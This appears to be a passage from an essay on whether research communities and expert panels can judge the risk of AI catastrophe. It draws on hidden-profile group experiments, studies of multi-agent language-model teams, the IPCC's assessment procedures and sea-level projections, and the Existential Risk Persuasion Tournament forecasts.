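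But in a good division of labour, people can work on different things and still agree on how promising each one is. The chemists who build models know that X-rays are more likely to work. Field's respondents, by contrast, disagree about the danger itself, and many do not know the ideas the other side relies on. Specialization also does not fully explain the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training who share an employer and study the same data often disagree sharply about the risk.

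Camps can still serve a community, as du Toit's stubbornness did, provided each side would recognize and use a good result from the other. Neither survey measured this. Doing so would require looking at what researchers work on, whose papers they cite and whether findings on one side change experiments on the other. The surveys do suggest that conditions for such exchange are poor, because people can hardly use a result if they have never heard of the problem it addresses.

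Both surveys also reached very few, if any, of the economists, security specialists and political scientists who study the other parts of this composite question. Even a perfect division of labour among AI researchers would cover only part of it.

### Can a community be an expert if nobody combines its results?

There is a reasonable case that a research community can be an expert even when nobody directs it. Nobody was in charge of research on ulcers, and the field eventually found the cause. Scientists publish their results, argue about them and put the ones that hold up into textbooks, which slowly combines what they know. Requiring such a community to have a chairperson before we call it an expert seems to confuse expertise with formal organization.

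The case against treating a research community as an expert is that Goldman's expert can answer new questions, which a community without a procedure for answering cannot do. Anyone who asks the world's AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is will get thousands of numbers. Magnus (2007) argues that we can describe a system as distributed cognition only if we think of it as performing a task. This is easy for a particular research project, but he thinks that accounts of science as a whole, including Kitcher's, run into trouble because of the function they give it. The AI research community has no common task like that of the *Palau*'s team, which had to find the ship's position. Most AI researchers are not trying to estimate the risk of catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly separates courts and panels from social systems such as science and its rewards, which philosophers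 judge by how well they help people find the truth.

Which side is right depends on the kind of question. The chemists are looking for one structure by two routes, and either route is enough. Once one team succeeds and publishes, everybody has the answer. A community can be an expert on questions like this without combining its members' findings.

Answering a composite question requires answering all its parts. Suppose the six researchers need both A and B to succeed. If they all work on A, their chance is now zero. The best split, with three on each, gives only 0.7 × 0.35, or about 0.25, and somebody still has to combine the two results. Giving credit for being first does little to encourage this last step, since a person who combines other people's findings has usually discovered none of them.

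The research community is therefore better described as a source of material for an expert on AI catastrophe than as an expert itself. Forecasting panels and assessment bodies try to make an expert from this material, but they can only use what the community has produced. If hardly anyone has studied how governments would respond to a first serious accident, a panel will have to guess, however well it combines the research that does exist.

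## Experiments on whether groups pool what members separately know

The obvious way to combine what a research community knows is to have people who know different things talk to each other. Psychologists have tested how well this works since the 1980s, mainly with a task called the hidden profile. In this task, the facts that everyone in the group knows point to one option, but all the facts together point to a better one.

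*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a very small example. Three jurors have five pieces of evidence between them, which we can treat as equally strong:

| | Evidence of guilt | Evidence of innocence | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | G1, G2 | N1 | Guilty |
| Juror 2 | G1, G2 | N2 | Guilty |
| Juror 3 | G1, G2 | N3 | Guilty |
| All the evidence | G1, G2 | N1, N2, N3 | Not guilty |

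All three jurors lean towards guilty, so a vote convicts the suspect, even if the jurors weight their votes by confidence. Delegating to specialists, which worked for Ann and Ben, doesn't help because all five facts bear on the same question and no juror is the specialist on it. The jury can reach the right verdict only if its members tell each other what they know.

### The first experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students at Miami University in Ohio to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best by design, with eight good points, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good points, four bad and eight neutral. The students read about the candidates, handed back the descriptions and then met in groups of four.

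In some groups, every student had read all the facts. In the others, each student had read all of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and a different two from everyone else in the group. In some of these groups, the descriptions made B look best to every student. In the rest, two students had descriptions that favoured B and two had descriptions that favoured C. The members of every group still had all the facts between them, and Stasser and Titus had warned the students that others might know things they did not.

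| What members had read | Students preferring A before discussion | Students preferring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Part, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Part, some favouring B and some C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Only 7 of the 38 groups with divided information (18 percent) chose A, and all seven included at least two students who already preferred A. Stasser and Titus had expected a split between B and C to make groups search more thoroughly, but it made no significant difference. Of all 56 groups, 52 chose the candidate who had the most supporters at the start, or one of two who were tied, so a vote without discussion would have produced much the same result.

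Many later experiments found the same problem. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that they found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. This is probably a ratio of odds. In that case, if 80 percent of fully informed groups chose correctly, about 33 percent of groups with a hidden profile would.

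### Why members don't mention what only they know

Probability partly explains why groups discuss shared facts more than unshared ones. Suppose each of four people has a 30 percent chance of remembering and mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to only one of them comes up 30 percent of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 76 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁴ is about 0.76. With eight people, a fact known to everyone comes up 94 percent of the time, but a fact known to only one still comes up 30 percent of the time. Larger groups do tend to talk longer and spend more of that time on shared facts, but they don't necessarily bring out more unshared facts.

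People also defend their early preferences. Stasser and Titus suggest that members find it easier to remember facts that support their favourite, and feel that others expect them to argue for it. After discussion, students in the divided groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had already read these. They did not remember significantly more of the bad points that others could have told them about.

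This bias appears even when people do not take part in a discussion. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates and then a written record of a discussion in which every fact came out. They still hardly ever solved the hidden profile. Groups need to bring out the facts, but that may not be enough, because people judge new facts by whether they fit what they already think.

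Members also trust a fact more when a colleague confirms it, and nobody can confirm a fact that only one member knows. Shared arguments also come up repeatedly, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes members' failure to correct for the effect of this repetition. Support from two people is often a good reason to trust a claim, but it is a weaker reason if both took the claim from the same report.

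### What helps groups share

In an experiment reported in Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. A group therefore has more to gain from bringing out new facts than from talking less about familiar ones.

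It can help if members know who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for an arrangement in which each person remembers some things and whom to ask about the rest. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of the research, lists several things that bring out unshared facts, including awareness of one another's expertise, disagreement, and asking members to recall what they know before they meet.

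Acquaintances probably have more transactive memory than strangers. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups look for the culprit in a criminal case. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When different members held the critical clues, groups in which at least some members knew each other did better. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while groups of acquaintances pooled their information. Transactive memory could explain this, but acquaintances may also find it easier to speak up.

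Assigned roles can help too. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more facts, both shared and unshared, than groups left to talk freely. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the favoured option, made better decisions but had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger.

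In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a facilitator. They put 414 people into 138 groups of three, and each group used text chat to choose one of three candidates for a university post. The model, which was not given the right answer, summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 percent of groups without the model and 56.5 percent with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

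Better pooling may explain only part of this substantial improvement. Each group had six facts about the right candidate that were each known to only one member. Groups without the model mentioned 1.7 of them on average, those with private messages 1.9 and those with public messages 2.3. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 was not significant, yet private messages improved decisions just as much as public ones. Groups with the model were also much more likely to vote unanimously, and only unanimous groups could count as correct, so some of them may just have been better at reaching agreement.

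If a group discusses the facts before anyone states a preference, nobody has a public position to defend. A Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds, also reduces the pressure to defend one. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants had only private preferences and still failed. Discussing facts first would work best if people did it before they had made up their minds, which is hard to arrange with specialists who have worked on AI risk for years.

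### Are some groups better at thinking in general?

If a group that does well on one task tends to do well on others, outsiders could test a panel on questions with known answers before trusting it on AI catastrophe. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for this kind of general ability in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). Psychologists had long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that a single statistical factor accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in their scores.

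Woolley and colleagues gave 40 three-person groups tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.28, and one factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation. This factor predicted how well the groups then played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. The members' average intelligence did not significantly predict their group's performance at draughts. A second study, of 152 groups, found a similar factor that accounted for 44 percent of the variation.

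Groups scored higher on the factor if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, shared the talking more equally and included more women. The last effect seemed to come largely from women's better scores on the emotion-reading test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the factor.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these results. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 14 studies and found that every attempt by Woolley or her collaborators had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. They also pooled eight samples and found a correlation of only 0.26 between the factor and performance on a later task. About 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect the main correlations reliably. Credé and Howardson had already reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did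 not support a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, then pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. But Riedl and Woolley's team had done all 22 studies, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams*, and the analysis left out published studies that used other tests. Rowe, Hattie and Munro's own experiment, with only 29 groups, found two factors instead of one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the 22 studies in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* and found that the best-fitting model had separate factors for memory, attention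 and reasoning under a general one.

There is decent evidence that some groups do better than others across the tasks in one team's tests, but much less evidence that this ability extends to every kind of problem. Rowe, Hattie and Munro cite a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found that a single factor explained group performance only on well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, while tasks that involved planning, conflict or creativity needed several factors. Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe is much more like those less structured tasks, so a panel's score on logic puzzles would be weak evidence of its expertise.

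### Teams of language models

People now use teams of language models for research and forecasting, often in the hope that several models will catch what one would miss. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, a team must choose where to flee from a disaster. Every member knows that two towns are ready to receive people and that a mudslide has blocked the trails up a nearby hill. One member knows that the river is just below the bridge to the first town, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. Neither fact matters much alone, but together they rule out the bridge. Two more facts rule out the tunnel to the second town, so the team should take the road up the hill.

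Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for a single model that had all the facts. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 used a complete set of facts better than people did, but it was worse at assembling one. Its larger teams also gained less from discussion. Teams of three improved by 35 percentage points and teams of seven by less than one, though most team sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks.

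Li and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing how teams communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals everything at once | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The models could combine the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that they did not share what they knew. In the exchange procedure, each agent spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarized the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Human panels could easily try the same procedure.

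Instructing one agent to disagree raised the accuracy of a four-agent GPT-4.1 team from 23.3 to 49.2 percent, but lowered that of a Gemini 2.5 Flash team from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the percentages are out of date, but experiments with newer models also found that discussion can fail.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, explain some of these failures with a simple model. An agent whose private answer differs from the majority's gives the majority's answer anyway with probability *c*. If it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider when it sees others disagree, and *γ* measures how strongly this favours the right answer over the wrong one. If nearly every agent starts out wrong, each round multiplies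 the share with the right private answer by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

The correct minority grows only if this number is above 1, so *c* must be below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, for example, discussion can correct the team only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 percent of the time.

In tests of nine models, discussion helped less the further *c* rose above this threshold. Agents hid less disagreement when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Surprisingly, discussion helped more when Mansuri and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning on, agents adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own answers, much as Stasser and Titus's students did.

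In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams performed 6.3 to 41.1 percent worse than their best member, even when told which member that was. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams compromised more. This protected them against members that deliberately gave bad answers. But transactive memory is useful only if a group is willing to defer to the member it has identified as the expert.

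### How far this applies to expert panels

Most of these experiments used small groups of strangers, often students, who talked briefly about a problem they had no stake in. A panel of specialists may meet for months, read drafts and know one another's work, all of which should make pooling easier. It can also consult written evidence, while Stasser and Titus's students had to rely on memory.

The experimenters also designed the shared facts to mislead. When shared and unshared facts support the same choice, a group can ignore most of what its members know and still choose correctly. Nobody knows how often panels on AI face a real hidden profile, so we can't use the failure rates in these experiments to estimate how often such panels are wrong. But if the shared facts were always enough, there would be little reason to assemble people from different fields.

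In other ways, a panel's task is harder. Any student can understand a fact about a candidate as soon as someone mentions it, but an economist may not see why a security specialist's finding matters. The experiments also had a right answer that members could recognize once they had the facts. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested whether groups are less likely to overlook unshared facts when they believe their evidence is enough to settle a case. A panel on AI catastrophe cannot believe its evidence is enough, and the answer never becomes obvious.

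Experimenters can tell whether a group has pooled its knowledge because they handed out the facts. To check a real panel, an outsider would need a record of what each member knew and thought before the first meeting. The panel could easily produce one by asking all members to write down the most important things they know that the others may not, and publishing these notes with its verdict.

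## How the climate panel reaches collective judgements

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors similar advice. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each member of a writing team write down how uncertain they think a finding is before the team discusses it.

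The IPCC, established in 1988, is probably the best-known assessment body in the world. It does no research of its own, and 195 governments take part in it. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate, the effects of climate change and the ways to limit it. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that people often compare the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI to the IPCC.

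### From thousands of papers to one summary

The IPCC (2013) sets out the main steps in its rules of procedure:

1. Governments agree on an outline for each report. Governments and observer organizations then nominate experts, and the elected leaders of each working group choose a team of authors for every chapter. They aim for a mix of fields, scientific views and regions.
2. The lead authors draft their chapter from the published research and can ask other experts to contribute parts of it.
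3. Outside experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have properly considered the comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
4. The leaders of the working group draft a short summary for policymakers, and government delegates go through it line by line until they agree on every sentence.
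5. The IPCC's chair leads a team that combines the working groups' findings in a synthesis report of 30 to 50 pages, with its own summary of 5 to 10 pages. Governments take another five to seven working days to agree on these.

According to Hicks and Ward, the 2013 report on physical science alone had 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors. With so many people involved, the IPCC has to combine their work in stages. A chapter team combines papers, a summary combines chapters, and the synthesis report combines the work of all three working groups. At each stage, the rules require the shorter text to be consistent with the longer one it draws on.

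The IPCC's rules allow for disagreement about the science. Lead authors must record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, a duty Skea (2025) repeats in a presentation on how the IPCC works. If governments cannot reach consensus when they approve a report, the IPCC principles require them to explain their differing views and, on request, record them.

Consensus among 195 governments can be hard to reach even on practical matters. In late 2025 they again failed to agree on a timetable for the next set of reports. Many governments wanted the reports in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted longer to read them before approval (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

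### Confidence and likelihood

The authors use two scales to say how sure they are of a finding. The first, confidence, runs from very low to very high and depends on evidence and agreement. The authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Agreement mainly means agreement in the published research, not among the authors themselves. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of it point the same way, much as the *Palau*'s third bearing supported the first two.

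Confidence is not a probability. For that the authors use the second scale, likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% or more |
| Very likely | 90% or more |
| Likely | 66% or more |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | 33% or less |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% or less |

Authors should state a likelihood only if they have high or very high confidence in it. If they know too little, they should describe the evidence and agreement instead. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they do not know. This rule is useful for any panel, since a probability of 50 percent can come from careful study or from having no idea.

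Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021) use both scales in the physical science summary in *Climate Change 2021*. They have high confidence that sea level rose by about 3.7 millimetres a year between 2006 and 2018, and judge it very likely that human influence has been the main cause of the rise since at least 1971. On whether people have caused the Antarctic ice sheet to lose ice, they report only "limited evidence, with medium agreement". They state as fact that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Numbers in curly brackets after each finding identify the chapter sections that support it.

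### Whose judgement is it?

The 2021 report found that melting land ice has become the largest cause of rising seas. The final draft of the chapter attributed about 35 percent of the rise between 2006 and 2018 to ice sheets. The summary that governments approved that August went further, saying that all land ice, meaning glaciers and ice sheets together, was the largest contributor in those years. A list of edits in the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021) then added this sentence to the chapter in two places to match the summary.

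The rules allow a summary to change the chapter it summarizes only to keep the two consistent, and in this case the sentence followed from the chapter's own numbers. The authors were also correcting those numbers at the time, which lowered the ice sheets' share from 35 percent to 27. Glaciers and ice sheets together still came to about 45 percent, compared with 39 percent for the expansion of sea water as it warms. Another edit did change the meaning slightly. The chapter had expressed low confidence in simulations of both past and future Antarctic sea ice, but the new wording mentioned only the future.

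Whose judgement a report from the panel expresses depends on the part one is reading. The lead authors are responsible for the chapters, which governments accept as balanced overall without agreeing to each sentence. The cover must carry a statement that governments have not approved the report in detail. The summary for policymakers expresses what the authors could support and the governments would jointly accept, regardless of what the delegates privately thought.

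Velasco and colleagues note that governments may influence what the summaries emphasize or soften. But governments can then hardly dismiss a text they have approved. An outsider who suspects that they have weakened a finding can follow the references in curly brackets back to the chapter. As the edits show, though, the published chapter may already reflect the approved summary, in which case the earlier drafts are a better comparison.

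### What the 2007 report left out

The West Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea levels by three to six metres if it disintegrated, though this would take centuries or longer. In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why the 2007 report gave no projection for the ice sheet.

The previous report, in 2001, had treated the ice sheet as stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for what might happen later. Scientists then observed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than their models predicted. When the panel wrote its 2007 report, its scientists could no longer trust the models, but they did not agree on what to use instead.

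In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues describe four options for the panel's writers. They could use the old models and warn readers about them, present several rough estimates side by side, or describe their figures as a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth, which was to add up the causes they could calculate reasonably well and assume that the recent faster flow of ice would continue unchanged. This gave a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the last decade of the century, depending on emissions.

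A note on the table of results said the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The report also warned that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that its authors knew too little to give an upper bound (quoted in GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*). O'Reilly and colleagues think many readers remembered the numbers but overlooked the warnings.

The chapter behind the summary did test other assumptions. The IPCC (2007) calculated that the sea would rise by 0.02 metres less if the faster flow turned out to be temporary, and estimated that the top of the range would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher if the flow sped up in proportion to global warming. It said it could not judge how likely any of these possibilities was. But the upward correction was at least five times as large as the downward one, so the middle assumption, which looked neutral, was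 close to the most optimistic.

O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that the new observations were the main reason for the missing projection, and that the IPCC's organization made matters worse because the writing teams were new and the report divided the subject among its chapters differently from before. Nobody they interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. They add that the IPCC's writers may have been right not to force one, but could have published the range of possible numbers and said openly that they disagreed.

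Other IPCC authors did that in the same round of reports. Those who assessed how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide showed the full spread of plausible results, and the working group on the effects of climate change gave a range for long-term ice loss. So the IPCC's rules did not force anyone to leave out the ice sheets. The climate scientist Judith Curry, often a critic of the IPCC, found no misconduct in the episode either. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she blamed overconfidence in the 2001 report and the failure in 2007 to explain clearly what had changed.

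### How the 2021 report handled the same uncertainty

| | 2007 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main projections | 0.18–0.59 m by 2090–2099, across all scenarios | 0.28–0.55 m by 2100 with very low emissions, 0.63–1.01 m with very high emissions |
| Measured from | 1980–1999 | 1995–2014 |
| Left out of these ranges | Future rapid changes in ice flow | Processes that authors could not project with at least medium confidence |
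| What it said about higher values | They are possible, with no upper bound | Nearly 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 are possible with very high emissions |

The 2021 report still left the least understood ice processes out of its main ranges, but this time it also gave a figure for how far the sea might rise if those processes took hold. According to the summary, quoted in RealClimate (2021), such a rise "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes".

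The main ranges are also easy to misread. The authors call them "likely", which means they give the true figure at least a 66 percent chance of falling inside. If the remaining probability, up to about a third, is split evenly between the two ends, there could be a one-in-six chance that very high emissions would raise the sea by more than 1.01 metres, even without counting the processes that the range leaves out, so a city would be making a serious mistake if it treated 1.01 metres as the worst case.

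Publishing a worst case has its own risks. In a 2024 SciTechDaily report, researchers including Mathieu Morlighem disputed the physics behind the extreme projection, though they still expect the ice sheet to retreat rapidly. Morlighem pointed out that planners often look at high-end figures when deciding whether to build sea walls or move people away from the coast, so a figure that is too high can do harm.

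### Do such bodies err on the side of caution?

Brysse and colleagues argue that the 2007 report was part of a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed several comparisons of past projections with what happened and found that climate scientists had mostly underestimated the changes, though critics had long accused them of exaggerating. For example, the 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models had projected, and the projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

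Brysse and colleagues argue that this is partly because researchers admire restraint, and so demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Scientists are also criticised more for overstating a danger than for understating it. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole might open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses about future climate were often more pessimistic than the ones in IPCC reports.

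They also suspect the tendency is stronger in groups than in individuals. Soon after the 2007 report, several scientists published their own estimates of sea-level rise, some as high as two metres. Oppenheimer, Oreskes and others developed the argument in *Discerning Experts* (2019), a book about assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They think assessment bodies should worry less about presenting a single view and do more to explain their disagreements.

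Some of the 2007 authors defended their judgement to Brysse and colleagues as the best they could make with the information available. The rough methods for estimating ice loss were new, and the papers describing them either had not passed peer review or came out after the IPCC's deadline. A body that reviews published research will always be somewhat behind it, and this lag will look like caution whenever new findings are worse than earlier ones.

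The evidence that the IPCC understates climate change is also mixed. Brysse and colleagues themselves report that its first assessment projected too much warming and that the next three were about right on temperature. On hurricanes, the IPCC was slightly more forceful than a later group of ten specialists. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate researcher Alexis Berg rejects a broader version of that claim and says that scientists have made largely consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

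Much of the evidence for underestimation comes from sea level and ice, and some of the comparisons use the same data, so they are not all independent. They also cover short periods. Even the panel's 2007 range for sea level rise may prove correct. The Antarctic Environments Portal puts the recent rise at about 4.7 millimetres a year. At that rate, the sea would be roughly 0.44 metres higher in the mid-2090s than in 1990, which is in the upper half of the range, but the rise is accelerating.

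On balance, the IPCC's projections have been accurate for temperature but too low for ice loss and, for a time, sea level rise. This is weak evidence that scientists are timid in general, and better evidence that projections come out too low when an important process is hard to model and can only make things worse.

### Why agreement can hide the worst outcomes

This problem could arise even if every member of a body were fearless. When people add up several causes and leave out the one they disagree about, they in effect set it to zero. That does little harm if the missing cause is as likely to lower the total as to raise it, but if it can add a great deal and subtract almost nothing, the total will be too low.

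Suppose a panel considers three separate routes to AI catastrophe. Its members agree that each of the first two has a probability of 1 percent, but their estimates for the third range from 0.1 to 20 percent. If the panel reports only what its members agree on, it will give a total of about 2 percent, which leaves out the route that some members think is by far the most dangerous.

The panel could instead look for wording that everyone accepts. On the IPCC's scale, all the members could call the third route "unlikely", because the term covers any probability from 0 to 33 percent. But that label would hardly help a government decide how much to spend on prevention, since the members' highest estimate is 200 times their lowest.

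Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe effects, and to give numbers where they can. The 2021 report did this for sea level, but it gave the size of the extreme rise without a probability, so a coastal city cannot tell whether to prepare for a risk of one in ten or one in a thousand. A panel on AI catastrophe could publish the statement all its members accept alongside each member's probabilities for the worst outcomes, with the reasons for the highest and lowest. Critics could then examine those reasons, as Morlighem and colleagues examined the physics of the ice.

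## Forecasting panels on AI catastrophe

The climate panel reviews published research, so it can say little about the probability of an outcome that hardly anyone has studied. Forecasting panels avoid this problem by asking their members for probabilities directly. The best-known attempt to do this for AI catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

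The tournament had 169 participants. About half were domain experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people (usually generalists) with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. The experts knew the subjects, but most had not shown that they could estimate the probabilities of future events well. The superforecasters had, though mainly on political and economic questions that would be settled within a few months. The organizers hoped each group would supply what the other lacked.

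*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and it is hard to find earlier events that can serve as proxies for the final outcome.

### Making one group out of two

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a process in four stages:

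1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them in teams, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that the two kinds of participant had to argue with each other.
4. Each merged team read another team's forecasts and reasons, and its members could revise their own a last time.

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organizers paid for accurate forecasts of nearer events, for explanations that improved other people's forecasts, and for correct guesses about what other participants would predict. The last method, reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think carefully about questions whose answers nobody can check. But it rewards accuracy only if the other participants' forecasts are accurate, and if they share a mistake, people can earn money by predicting that mistake.

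The group may not have covered the field of AI well. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also found the discussion spread too thinly, because the organizers gave each person at least 15 questions to focus on and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants, so others may have had a better experience.

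### Four months of argument

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median forecasts for AI were:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The experts' figures are about six and eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion, although both had reason to share their best arguments.

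They think this makes more sense if the participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions where a wrong answer would never embarrass them. It would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by the laws of probability. As evidence, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

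The first observation has another explanation. Someone who thinks that AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses human abilities, and that this is some way off, would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The second observation is more troubling for a group, because people who misjudge what their colleagues believe will probably not argue about the right things.

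McCluskey's account suggests that lack of time mattered too. Many superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress in AI was hype. His main success was with someone who thought that how an AI could understand causes was a deep mystery. That person became less sure of this after McCluskey pointed him to work on the problem. McCluskey guessed that he had several similar doubts that never came up. Leaving such doubts undiscussed is a familiar way for a group to fail to pool what its members know, but more time might not have been enough. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, most kept their forecasts.

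In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an AI catastrophe, similarly defined, at 6 percent, about three times the superforecasters' figure. By the following summer they had raised it to 15 percent. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about such risks. A pooled forecast can therefore depend heavily on who takes part.

### What the first 38 answers show

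By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It reviewed them that September and reported the main findings in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened:

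| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For instance, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

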